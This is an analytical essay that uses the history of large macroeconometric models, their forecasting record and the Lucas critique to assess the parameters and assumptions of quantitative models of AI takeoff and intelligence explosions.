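# What the decline of large macroeconomic models suggests for quantitative models of AI takeoff

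## What structural economic models and AI takeoff models are

A macroeconomic model is a set of equations linking an economy's totals, such as income, consumption and investment, so that an economist can work out how one changes when another does. In the 1950s and 1960s, economists in universities and governments built large models of this kind, the largest with hundreds of equations, and used them to forecast the economy and compare policies. The models lost most of their academic standing in the 1970s. Diebold (1997) opens *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting* by saying that the reports of their death "are not exaggerated".

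Since about 2020, researchers have built similarly ambitious models of AI takeoff, the passage from AI that automates a modest share of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it or far exceeds humans. Each modeller sets the start and end points differently. These models forecast how fast AI will automate work, research and its own development. Like the old economic models, they consist of equations meant to represent causes, filled in with numbers from the past and run forward into conditions that have never occurred. It is therefore worth checking whether they share the old models' faults, though an economy in 1970 and an AI company in 2026 are different enough that we can't assume they do.

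### A two-equation economy

Suppose the households of some country spend 100 whatever happens, plus three quarters of their income. National income is, by definition, what households spend plus what firms invest. With C for consumption, Y for income and I for investment:

C = 100 + 0.75Y

Y = C + I

The 100 and the 0.75 are parameters, which the economist estimates from past data and then holds fixed. Investment is an exogenous input, which means that the economist supplies its value instead of deriving it from the equations. Income and consumption are endogenous, which means that the two equations together determine them. If investment is 200, substituting the first equation into the second and solving gives a forecast of 1,200 for income and 1,000 for consumption.

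If investment rises to 250, income rises to 1,400. The extra 50 of investment produces an extra 200 of income because the system contains a loop. The 50 becomes somebody's income, that person spends 37.5 of it, the 37.5 becomes somebody else's income, and so on. Each round is a quarter smaller than the one before, so the total increase converges to 200.

*A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947* (Christ 1951) uses nearly this pair of equations to explain the method of the Cowles Commission, the research group that developed much of the theory behind it. The model it revises, by the economist Lawrence Klein, had fifteen endogenous variables and fourteen exogenous ones, including government expenditure and the yearly increase in the number of families. Some of its equations were definitions, like the second equation above, and held exactly. Others described behaviour,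 like the consumption equation, and held only up to a random disturbance, because people's spending doesn't follow a formula exactly.

### Causes, correlations and two sorts of forecast

The consumption equation is structural because it is meant to represent a cause, which is how households decide what to spend. A model built from such equations is a structural model. A statistician who knows nothing about households could instead plot past income against past investment and find that the points fall along the line Y = 400 + 4I. That line is a reduced-form relation, an observed statistical relation used without a claim about what causes it. It forecasts next year's income as well as the two equations do, and it is easier to estimate. Christ granted this, provided that the structure behind the data does not change.

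Then the government introduces a 20 percent income tax and saves the proceeds. Households still spend three quarters of what they take home, which is now 60 percent of what they earn. With investment at 250, income is 875, but the statistician's line still gives 1,400. The true slope has dropped from 4 to 2.5, which the statistician could not have predicted from the old data. The economist can recalculate income because she knows that the 4 came from 1/(1 − 0.75) and that the tax lowers the 0.75 to 0.6. Christ concluded that "the reduced form is not enough" for prediction under a known change of structure.

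Even the economist, though, assumed that households would go on spending the same share of their take-home pay once the tax existed. Robert Lucas criticized assumptions of this kind in 1976. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, is that relations estimated under one policy can change when the policy changes, because people change their expectations and decisions.

A conditional forecast is a forecast of what happens if a stated policy or assumption holds, such as "If the government brings in the tax and firms invest 250, income will be 875." An unconditional forecast, such as "Income next year will be 1,400," has no stated conditions. Whoever makes it is claiming that the guesses about investment and the absence of a tax are right, as well as the arithmetic. Diebold argued that conditional forecasts about policy need a structural model, whereas a forecaster can often make an unconditional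 one just by extrapolating a series from its own past values.

AI forecasting uses both kinds. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) extrapolated a recent trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and projected that by mid-2028 these systems would complete tasks that take an expert several months. They didn't need to explain why the trend exists to do this. Takeoff models address harder questions, such as how fast progress would go if AI did all the research while the stock of chips stayed the same. Nobody has data from such a world, so the modeller has to reason from causes.

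### The research feedback loop

The central cause in these models is a feedback loop. As Chan and colleagues describe it, better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which produces better AI systems. They list four frictions that slow the loop: diminishing returns, limits on compute (computing power) and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take time, such as training runs of three months or more.

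Most modellers write down the loop with an equation from economics, the semi-endogenous growth model, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In a model of this type research effort produces progress, but each further advance takes more effort than the last. If A is the quality of software and L is research effort, then

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

Here δ only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, keeps it at 1 or below because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work and need coordinating, which is called "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) measures "fishing out", the tendency for new ideas to become harder to find as A rises. With a constant number of human researchers, growth in this equation keeps slowing. In Jones's account, a growing population kept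 technology growing.

AI can add another population of researchers. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so if software needs half as much computation per task, a thousand chips can do the work of two thousand. Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does. Research effort is then proportional to effective compute, or L = K × A, where K is the physical compute that runs the AI researchers and A is software efficiency. Software efficiency therefore affects its own growth rate. If K is fixed, that growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up when λ is larger than β. Modellers often write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. A software intelligence explosion is acceleration that sustains itself with fixed hardware and fixed human labour.

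Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research. With these values, when software quality doubles, the AI workforce also doubles, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^1.40, or 2.64. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^1.01, or 2.01. Growth is then 1.31 times as fast as before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6, and after about 17 months progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the two exponents were swapped, the second doubling would take 5.9 months, and each later one would take longer still.

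This is the same kind of arithmetic as in the two-equation economy, where each round of spending was three quarters of the last. But Christ expected the solutions of his equations not to "explode", except in hyperinflations, whereas takeoff modellers are studying the explosion itself. Taken literally, their equation with r above 1 sends software quality to infinity by a definite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this, and expects the equation to stop matching reality some time before then. Even before that point, modellers are applying the equation far outside the evidence, since, as Chan and colleagues point out, economists have checked equations of this family against growth rates of a few percent a year.

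The calculation also left out every friction except diminishing returns. To bring in compute, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replaced plain research effort with a blend of labour L and the compute R that researchers use for experiments:

effort = [γR^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma) sets the importance of compute. The more important parameter is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, the laboratory raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. With σ = 2, effective research effort rises thirtyfold. With σ = 0.5, it not quite doubles, and adding more researchers can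 never raise it past double.

The result therefore depends heavily on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, the earlier condition still applies, and λ has to exceed β. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, an explosion with fixed compute requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research institute Epoch AI reasoned similarly that if the inputs are complements, the acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. It added that it knew of no good estimate of how complementary they are.

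Tasks that only humans can do create a bottleneck with the same mathematical form. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore dropped the assumption that AI already does everything and let the automated share of research tasks grow with A. In that model, an explosion occurs only if efficiency improves fast enough to keep enlarging the AI workforce and the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough that those tasks do not hold back the rest, and exceeding one condition cannot make up for missing the other.

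### Four questions to put to any such model

A model can be judged by whether its parameters stay stable when policy changes, whether they stay stable over time, whether the data can determine them, and whether publishing the forecast changes the outcome. A model can do well on any one of these criteria and badly on another.

For AI, a policy change comparable to the tax would be a government cap on the chips that a company may use for research. Existing estimates of r come from years in which compute grew very fast, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of what looks like software progress may really be the effect of more compute. If so, r under a cap would be lower than the estimates. But companies that could not buy more chips would also have a strong reason to look for methods that need fewer of them, and finding such methods would ease the bottleneck. Only this second effect involves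 people changing their decisions in response to a rule, which was Lucas's concern. A modeller who applies today's estimate of r to a world with a cap is probably using the wrong number, and it is hard to say whether that number is too high or too low.

Parameters can also change when policy has not. Economists use the term "structural break" for a lasting change in the parameters of the process that generates the data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long the tasks that an AI model completes half the time take a skilled human. Tadepalli reports that this length doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days since 2023. The calibration uses the faster figure because it covers the years in which companies have applied advanced AI to research. That choice is sensible, but it assumes the newer pace will last. r also cannot stay above 1 forever, because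 computation has physical limits, though nobody knows how far off they are.

Economists call the question of whether data can determine a parameter at all the identification problem. Heckman (1999) points out in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* that many models with different causal interpretations may be consistent with the same data. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ illustrate this. Both use the same 27 yearly observations on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In the first, compute had become much cheaper relative to wages and the companies had shifted towards it, which gave σ = 2.58, meaning that compute and labour replace each other easily. The second measured compute in near-frontier experiments, which have become more expensive as the largest models have grown. This gave a σ of about zero, meaning that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.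 An explosion is possible under the first estimate, but the second nearly rules it out. The figures for research compute are also partly guesswork, since Whitfill and Wu applied a single reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024 to every company and year.

The exponents λ and β have a similar but less obvious problem. The value of 1.40 for λ is above the ceiling of 1 that Ord and Tadepalli impose. When research effort and software both grow at steady rates, only the ratio of the two exponents can be estimated from historical data. Setting λ to 1 while keeping that ratio makes β 0.72. The tenfold acceleration then takes about 23 months instead of 17, and such data can't show which result is right. The ratio is also uncertain. In two of the three subfields behind the averages, the 90 percent interval for r extends below 1. Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random from ranges meant to span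 the published evidence, and 49 percent of the draws led to an explosion. The paper rightly warns against reading that figure as a probability, because it depends on how wide the author made the ranges.

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome because people act on it, which makes it a self-affecting forecast. In the small economy described earlier, if an economist predicts a slump and firms believe it and cut investment from 200 to 150, income falls from 1,200 to 1,000. The forecast has changed investment, an exogenous input, while the model's parameters have stayed the same. Similarly, a forecast of fast takeoff could draw money into chips and bring the date forward, or alarm a government into restrictions and push it back. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, clearly hope to influence governments, since the article that contains the 17-month calculation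 also urges policymakers to prepare ways of pacing and constraining automated AI research. If governments did so and the acceleration never came, that would not show that the estimates of λ and β had been wrong.

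## The large models and their forecasting record, 1939 to 1975

### From Tinbergen to the forecasting firms

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen built the first models of this kind in the 1930s. He started with the Netherlands and then worked for the League of Nations, testing theories of the business cycle against statistics. His model of the United States, which the League published in 1939, had nearly fifty equations.

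In 1939 John Maynard Keynes criticised the first volume of Tinbergen's League of Nations study in the *Economic Journal*. He argued that Tinbergen's method could measure the strength of causes only if the economist already had a complete list of them and could measure each one. He thought that factors such as government policy, invention and the state of expectations, which can all affect investment, put many economic problems beyond the method's reach. He also doubted that the estimated coefficients would hold from one period to the next, and suggested splitting the data into shorter periods to see whether each gave similar results. Both objections apply to models of AI takeoff, and the first is especially serious because invention is what the modellers are trying to forecast.

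The models that followed nevertheless became known as Keynesian, because their builders took from Keynes the theory that spending drives output. Boumans and Duarte (2019), in *The History of Macroeconometric Modeling*, trace the practice from Tinbergen to Lawrence Klein at the Cowles Commission, and from there to the Federal Reserve, several universities and consulting firms. In 1955 Klein and Arthur Goldberger published a model of the United States with 25 equations. Even a model of that size took a long time to solve, because human assistants did the arithmetic with slide rules and mechanical calculators. According to the Richmond Fed's *Computer Models at the Fed*, the physicist Frank Adelman and the economist Irma Adelman started programming the model on a vacuum-tube computer in 1956. Frank's laboratory gave them one free hour of processor time and would charge $600 for each additional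 hour.

Better computers soon removed most of the drudgery. *An Analysis of the Forecasting Properties of U.S. Econometric Models* (Evans, Haitovsky and colleagues, 1972) reports that as late as 1963, only a group at the University of Michigan issued regular forecasts from an econometric model. By the end of the decade, the Wharton School in Philadelphia, the Office of Business Economics (OBE) in the Department of Commerce and several large corporations were doing the same. The Wharton model grew from about 30 behavioural equations to about 50. The Brookings model was larger still, and specialists wrote its sectors separately. Frank de Leeuw of the Federal Reserve contributed nineteen equations for finance.

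Forecasting also became a business. Wharton set up a non-profit company in 1969 to run its model. The Harvard economist Otto Eckstein founded Data Resources (DRI), and Michael Evans, who had built the first Wharton model, founded Chase Econometrics. Governments and central banks wanted to compare policies, and companies paid for predictions and scenarios. In 1979 the publisher McGraw-Hill bought DRI for more than $100 million.

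### Building the Fed-MIT-Penn model

Between 1966 and 1970, economists at the Federal Reserve built a model with academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Pennsylvania. *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling* (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2019) reconstructs the work from the builders' letters and reports.

The partners had different motives. Congressmen and economists were accusing the Fed of making policy without careful analysis, so its staff wanted a working model soon, to produce forecasts and trace how a change in bank reserves or the discount rate reached spending. Franco Modigliani of MIT and Albert Ando of Pennsylvania wanted to settle a dispute with Milton Friedman and David Meiselman, who had reported that the link between money and output was stronger and more stable than the Keynesian multiplier, the 4 in the small economy's Y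 = 400 + 4I. The dispute took up a hundred pages of the *American Economic Review* in December 1965. Both sides relied on reduced-form relations between two variables, and neither could show that its own was better. Modigliani and Ando concluded that they needed a structural model.

The team chose its equations, estimated them and ran trial simulations between the autumn of 1966 and the end of 1967. A graduate student typically took one block of the economy, such as housing, wages or business investment, gathered data and came back months later with a set of equations. Data and estimation methods differed from student to student. In December 1967 Ando told Modigliani that they had left out the rent equation because it was so poor, that the equation for the general price level was also unsatisfactory, and that the colleague working on wages had run into "all sorts of trouble".

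The team then had to make the blocks work together. In what it called a dynamic simulation, it solved the equations for one quarter, used the solution as the starting point for the next, and continued for up to 38 quarters. The numbers often grew explosively. The team considered it a major achievement when a run of 32 quarters stayed reasonably close to actual events. To find out which part was causing the errors, it could replace a variable's calculated values with the historical ones and rerun the rest of the model.

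Equations that fit well individually can give bad results together because a feedback loop magnifies small errors. Suppose households in the small economy spend 0.75 of each extra unit of income, but the economist estimates 0.80. The estimate is about 7 percent too high, but it makes the multiplier 5 instead of 4, which is 25 percent too high. Boumans and Duarte recount that in 1971 the economist Robert Hall told colleagues that the equations in the Fed-MIT-Penn and Brookings models all looked good individually but gave nonsensical results as a group. Takeoff models usually have far fewer equations, but their central feedback loop is stronger, so a small error in an exponent can matter even more.

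When a simulation went badly, the team changed the equations. In March 1968 de Leeuw found that the errors shrank if he made consumption depend less on current income and more on past income. This surprised Modigliani, because they had included current income on the theory that people put temporary gains into durable goods. De Leeuw made the change to improve the fit, but it also changed the model's policy results. The effects of policy now built up more slowly, and government spending had a larger effect than taxes.

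The Fed had a working version by November 1967 and the academics had theirs by the following summer. They merged the two into a single model only in early 1970, and the Fed's staff began using it that year. It initially had about 65 to 70 behavioural equations. By then the builders no longer expected ever to finish it. Ando explained in his notes on maintenance that some equations in any such model will drift because institutions change, statisticians redefine their data, or the theory behind an equation was wrong from the start.

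### Add factors

Merging and re-estimating the equations could take two or three months, and forecasters often needed a quicker remedy. One was the add factor, a judgmental correction that a forecaster adds to a model's equation or output. Suppose households in the small economy have spent about 10 more than the consumption equation gives in each of the last few quarters. The forecaster changes the 100 in that equation to 110 and solves again. With investment at 200, forecast income rises from 1,200 to 1,240, because the extra 10 of spending becomes income, part of which households spend again, and so on.

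Evans and colleagues describe how much judgment went into a Wharton or OBE forecast. Forecasters began by guessing the exogenous inputs, such as tax rates and defence spending. They then adjusted the constants in individual equations, perhaps because they expected a strike, or because an equation's errors had run in the same direction for several quarters. If the forecast still looked unreasonable, they changed some of these choices. Evans had made his first forecasts in 1963 with no adjustments, which he and his colleagues attribute to "a certain naivete".

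The adjustments improved the forecasts. Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974), in *Comparisons of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, compared the forecasters' own adjustments with other methods of adjusting the constants, and the forecasters' own gave the best results for unemployment and for both nominal and real gross national product (GNP). More surprisingly, Backhouse and Cherrier, citing the economist Ray Fair, report that forecasts from the Wharton and OBE models that relied on add factors and guessed inputs were more accurate than the same models' output when researchers later put in the true inputs. Evans and colleagues plausibly suggest in a footnote that a forecaster who knows the multipliers can choose guesses that produce a reasonable-looking answer, and that a wrong guess may then cancel an error in the equations.

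Critics considered this a fatal weakness. Karl Brunner, a monetarist, complained in 1973 that model builders needed so much "pragmatic numerology" to fit the data that a good forecast was no evidence for the theory in the model. Lucas agreed that the forecasters were successful but attributed their success to their own judgment. He thought that if an equation needs correcting in the same direction quarter after quarter, somebody has misunderstood the behaviour it describes. Robert Gordon wrote in 1972 that the economists maintaining the Brookings model had altered it so often that it had become "almost devoid of theory", though he thought better of the Wharton and Fed-MIT-Penn models.

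Arnold Kling, a former Fed economist, recalled that most customers of the forecasting firms cared more about the judgments of Eckstein and Evans, which entered the forecasts as add factors, than about the models. This made sense for a company that needed a good forecast of next year's sales and had no use for a theory of consumption.

The critics' complaint matters more when a government asks for advice. In the small economy, the add factor of 10 changes the level of the forecast but leaves the multiplier at 4. A forecaster could therefore be right every quarter for ten years with a badly wrong multiplier. Takeoff modellers often use judgment to choose parameters instead, such as the elasticity of substitution σ. A wrong choice changes how the whole system responds, and the modellers have no quarterly forecast errors from which to detect it.

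### Tests against simple extrapolation

To test how well the equations forecast on their own, several economists in the early 1970s ran them without add factors and compared the results with a method that used no economics. *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* (Nelson 1972) examined the Fed's model. Diebold calls the paper a classic among the studies that found that simple statistical extrapolations often forecast the economy just as well as the large models.

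The broadest comparison was Cooper's *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States* (1972). Cooper re-estimated seven models, including the Wharton and OBE models but not Brookings or Fed-MIT-Penn, on the same data from 1949 to 1960. He then used them to forecast each quarter from 1961 to 1965, one quarter ahead, with the true values of the exogenous inputs and no adjustments to the constants. He compared their forecasts with those of an autoregression, an equation that forecasts a variable as a weighted sum of its own past values, in this case from up to eight previous quarters.

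He measured accuracy by the mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, which penalises a few large errors more than many small ones. No single model was best overall. One by Gary Fromm gave the best forecasts of real GNP and of business investment in plant and equipment, and the Wharton model was best on inventories. But the autoregressions beat all the models on about 30 percent of the items on the spending side of the national accounts, about 90 percent on the income side, and nearly all prices and financial variables. This scoring favoured the models, since each autoregression had to beat the best of up to seven of them.

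Some of the models' errors were so much larger than the autoregression's that they look suspicious. For personal income, the mean squared error was 1.3 for the autoregression, 6.8 for Fromm's model and 718 for the OBE model. The square roots give a typical error of about $1 billion for the autoregression and $27 billion for the OBE model, for a forecast only three months ahead. The OBE model contained a constraint that kept total income close to total spending, and its builders suspected that Cooper had in effect removed it. He replied that he could not know how they would have allocated the discrepancy, and guessed that the effect was minor. His guess is hard to accept for errors this large, although Fromm's model also lost to the autoregression.

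Cooper also ran a test close to the one Keynes had proposed. For each equation, he divided the sum of squared errors over the twenty forecast quarters by the mean squared error in the years used for estimation. If nothing has changed, the ratio should be around 20, and he took anything above 31.4 as evidence of a structural break. Of the 18 consumption equations, 14 failed. For business investment in Klein's model, the ratio was 578. Most of the price equations passed, but the forecast quarters came about ten years before the high inflation of the 1970s.

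The model builders answered in the same volume. Stephen Goldfeld, whose own model was one of the seven, objected that nobody plans just one quarter ahead, and that autoregressions deteriorate quickly over longer periods. He and Michael McCarthy of Wharton also complained that Cooper had re-estimated the models mechanically. Several of the builders had deliberately left out the Korean War years, for example, and Cooper put them back in. McCarthy added that a real forecaster would have allowed for the tax changes of the period before they took effect. Three of the OBE model's builders supplied figures for a later version, covering 1955 to 1966. They give the average miss in real GNP, in billions of 1958 dollars:

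| Quarters ahead | Autoregression | OBE model, no adjustments | OBE model, automatic adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.09 | 2.35 |
| 2 | 6.93 | 4.28 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 11.39 | 5.43 | 4.92 |
| 6 | 14.43 | 5.98 | 5.82 |

The automatic adjustments are add factors set by a fixed rule based on the equation's recent errors, without anyone's judgment. They cut the forecast error by about a quarter for the next three months and make almost no difference a year and a half ahead. The model's forecasts are more accurate than the autoregression's at every horizon, with a larger advantage at longer horizons.

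Cooper pointed out that these forecasts covered the same years the builders had used to estimate the model. As Friedman had argued decades before, an investigator who tries enough equations will eventually find some that fit the past, so only later data can test them fairly. Cooper then ran a longer forecast, over 1961 and 1962, with the smallest of his seven models. Its typical error for real GNP was about $54 billion, compared with $25 billion for the autoregression. This is weak evidence too, because Cooper had converted that model from half-yearly to quarterly data and, as Goldfeld noted, changed its form in the process.

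Simple extrapolation forecast one quarter ahead at least as well as the large models did without add factors, but neither side had a convincing test for forecasts of a year or more. The model builders did not really dispute that the structure of the economy shifts. McCarthy listed wars, strikes, technical change and tax laws as causes, and described how forecasters kept updating their models in response. His defence implies that a model needs an expert to keep adjusting it, as the critics of add factors had argued.

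One can test a takeoff model the same way, by checking whether it forecasts better than a simple extrapolation of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. But the modeller would have to record the forecast before the results came in, and the test would cover only the period before takeoff, when extrapolation works best.

### High inflation with high unemployment

The large models included a trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When unemployment is low, employers compete for workers and raise wages, and firms pass the cost on in prices. When unemployment is high, wages and prices rise more slowly. In 1965 unemployment in the United States averaged 4.5 percent and consumer prices rose by 1.6 percent. In 1975 unemployment averaged 8.5 percent and prices rose by 9.1 percent, although the trade-off alone would imply inflation below the 1965 rate.

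The wage and price equations in the models were more elaborate than this, but they erred in the same direction. Backhouse and Cherrier report that after the oil crisis of 1973 the models systematically under-predicted inflation and forecasters had to rely increasingly on add factors. Christ reviewed a history of the field that Klein and two co-editors published in 1991, and regretted that it contained so little about this failure.

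A forecast can fail because its inputs were wrong, even if the model's equations were sound. In late 1967, many forecasters assumed that a 10 percent income tax surcharge would apply throughout 1968, but it took effect only in July. Evans and colleagues argue that a forecast that was too low by exactly the effect of this delay was better than an accurate one that assumed no surcharge. They add that one of the most important uses of a model is to warn a government of a slump that it then prevents, even though this makes the forecast wrong. It would also be unfair to expect an economist in early 1973 to have foreseen the oil embargo. One can test the equations by rerunning the model with the actual oil price and policies and checking whether it still predicts too little inflation. This test needs care, because the forecasters had chosen their add factors to suit the inputs they expected.

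Policy advice from a model can be wrong even when the model's forecasts are accurate. The advice consists of conditional forecasts, such as "If the government accepts two more points of inflation, unemployment will be one point lower." Whether that is true depends on the slope of the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. A forecaster can raise the constant in the price equation until it matches current inflation, which may make the forecasts accurate but leaves the slope unchanged. Lucas argued in 1976 that the advice was wrong because a lasting rise in inflation changes what people expect. The combination of high inflation and high unemployment from 1973 to 1975 fits his argument but does not establish it by itself, because the same combination could have appeared if the slope was correct and higher oil prices had pushed prices up at every level of unemployment.

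It is also unclear how much the Fed's model influenced its decisions. Arthur Burns, who became chairman in 1970, was sceptical of such models. Before each policy meeting, the staff prepared three scenarios, and members were supposed to converge on the middle one. Three people who worked under Burns at the Fed recalled that he had the staff write up his preferred policy as the middle scenario, whatever they would have forecast independently.

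## The Lucas critique of 1976 and the evidence for it

In the large models of the early 1970s, a government could keep unemployment down for as long as it accepted higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued in the late 1960s that any such gain would be temporary. To test their claim, economists simulated a lasting rise in inflation with most of the major models, and unemployment stayed down in the simulations. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), considered these tests irrelevant because the equations would change once a government tried to exploit them.

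### A trade-off that disappears when a government uses it

Suppose that in some country, with all figures in percent,

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In this account, only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment. Lucas's explanation was that producers see the prices of their own goods before they learn how prices in general are changing. When a baker can sell her bread for more, she can't tell whether people want more bread or all prices are rising. If she expected little inflation, she attributes part of the rise to higher demand for bread and bakes more.

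For years inflation has varied a little around 2 percent, and everyone expects 2 percent. An economist who cannot observe expectations plots unemployment against inflation and finds

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

The line fits the data perfectly. When the government asks what 6 percent inflation would do, she answers that unemployment would fall to 4 percent, and in the first year it does. Then people come to expect 6 percent inflation, and unemployment goes back to 6 percent even though inflation has not fallen. The new data lie along a different line, unemployment = 9 − 0.5 × inflation. If the government now returns to 2 percent inflation, unemployment rises to 8 percent until expectations come down.

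The builders of the real models knew that expectations mattered, and used past inflation to stand in for them. Lucas showed why this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that whenever inflation strays from 2 percent, 60 percent of the gap is usually still there a year later, and that people know this. They then expect 0.8 plus 0.6 times last year's inflation, and the economist's data follow

unemployment = 6.4 − 0.5 × inflation + 0.3 × last year's inflation

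If inflation is held at 6 percent forever, this equation predicts unemployment of 5.2 percent, but it would actually stay at 6 percent. The 0.3 coefficient came from people's experience that inflation tends to fall back towards 2 percent. They would stop expecting that if the government kept inflation at 6 percent.

The slope can also change. In Lucas's model it is proportional to τ² ÷ (σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of individual prices relative to the average, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If policy makes inflation more erratic, the baker learns to attribute more of any price rise to general inflation, and responds less. If the two variances start out equal and σ² then triples, the fraction drops from a half to a quarter. The slope in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so even completely unexpected inflation lowers unemployment only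 half as much as before.

### Parameters that depend on policy

Lucas stated the argument for models in general. Let y be the state of the economy, x the policy variables such as tax rates, θ (theta) the parameters and ε (epsilon) a random disturbance. A conventional model then has the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

In the two-equation economy described earlier, θ consists of the numbers 100 and 0.75. The economist estimates θ from past data, then compares policies by putting different paths of x into the equations while holding θ fixed.

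But F and θ describe decisions that people make, and those decisions depend on what people think will happen. A firm that is considering a new factory has to form some view of future taxes and prices. Suppose that policy follows a rule,

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

where λ is now a set of policy parameters, such as how sharply the central bank raises interest rates when inflation rises, and has nothing to do with the λ of the research equation. The η (eta) is another random disturbance. People who live under this rule learn roughly how policy behaves and decide accordingly, so θ depends on λ:

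y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

A new rule therefore affects the economy directly, through x, and indirectly, by changing θ. An economist who holds θ fixed leaves out the indirect effect. Better data would not fix this, because even the exact θ under the old rule would be wrong under the new one.

The same equations show why the critique need not apply to an unconditional forecast. If the policy rule stays the same, so do λ and θ(λ), and it doesn't matter that the estimated parameters mix technology, tastes and expectations. In the example, the line 7 − 0.5 × inflation forecasts unemployment without error as long as people keep expecting 2 percent inflation. But policy must actually stay the same, and leaving it out of the forecast doesn't ensure that. An extrapolation of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete avoids Lucas's objection only if companies and governments keep behaving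 as they did during the years the trend covers.

Lucas pointed out that forecasters did not behave as if θ were fixed. They ignored data from before 1947, kept re-estimating their equations and corrected the constants with add factors. These practices made sense if the parameters drifted. To describe the drift, Lucas used a model from the economists Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which θ moves by a small random amount each period, with no tendency to return to its earlier value.

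If the 0.75 in the small economy typically moves by 0.01 a quarter, then one quarter ahead it is probably between 0.74 and 0.76, and the multiplier is between 3.8 and 4.2. Random steps partly cancel, so after 100 quarters the typical movement is 0.1, which puts the multiplier between 2.9 and 6.7. A model can therefore give good forecasts for next quarter and be almost useless for comparing policies over 25 years. Lucas suspected that part of the drift came from people adapting to changes in policy. That would be a worse problem than random drift, because the drift would depend on the policy the economist wanted to evaluate.

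### Earlier warnings

Lucas acknowledged that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of this. In 1938 the economist Ragnar Frisch warned that structural change could undermine the work Tinbergen had begun, and proposed that economists look for relations with more "autonomy", meaning those that still hold when other parts of the economy change. Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues recount in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (2017) that Tinbergen's programme soon prevailed over Frisch's.

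Trygve Haavelmo used the example of a car to explain autonomy in 1944. A driver can record how fast the car goes on a flat, dry road for each position of the accelerator. The record is accurate and useful, but it has little autonomy, because it fails on a hill, in the wet or after a repair, whereas the laws that govern the engine continue to hold. Jacob Marschak then worked out when a decision-maker needs to know the underlying relationships. His 1953 example was a monopolist whose product is taxed. While the tax rate stays the same, the firm can find its most profitable output from past figures for output and profit. If the rate is about to change for the first time, the firm has to know its demand and its costs separately.

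Marschak's firm could still treat demand and costs as given. Lucas added that the supposedly structural relations may also change when policy does, because they depend on what people expect policy to be.

### Consumption and investment

Lucas's other two examples show how far wrong the usual method can go. One uses Friedman's theory of consumption, in which households spend a fixed share of their permanent income, the steady income they think they can count on. They estimate it from their past income, giving more weight to recent years. An economist who estimates how spending depends on past income will recover these weights and forecast well.

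Suppose the share is 0.9, and the government announces that it will pay every household an extra 1,000 a year forever. Permanent income immediately rises by 1,000 and spending by 900. The economist's equation treats the payment like any other rise in income, much of which has usually turned out to be temporary. With one reasonable set of weights, the equation gives a spending increase of 387 in the first year and 592 in the second, gradually approaching 900. If the government instead announces a single payment of 1,000, households that spread it over the future spend about 45 of it in the first year, but the equation again gives 387. It gives the same first-year figure for both policies because it contains no information about what the government has announced. Lucas noted that, for the same reason, an explicitly temporary income tax surcharge can cause errors in even short-term forecasts.

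The investment example is a tax credit that lets a company deduct part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by assuming that companies regarded each change as permanent. But governments often use tax credits to bring investment forward in a recession, which works best if companies expect the credit to end soon.

The important quantity is a company's cost of having a machine for a year, which is the purchase price plus interest minus the machine's value at the end of the year. The table uses Lucas's figures of 14 percent for interest and 15 percent for depreciation, with an invented credit of 10 percent on a machine that costs 100. In the last two rows, each credit lasts one year, and the next one comes after an average of five years without a credit.

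| Situation | Price paid | Interest | Value after a year | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, now or ever | 100 | 14.0 | 85.0 | 29.0 |
| Permanent credit | 90 | 12.6 | 76.5 | 26.1 |
| Occasional credit, currently off | 100 | 14.0 | 83.3 | 30.7 |
| Occasional credit, currently on | 90 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 17.6 |

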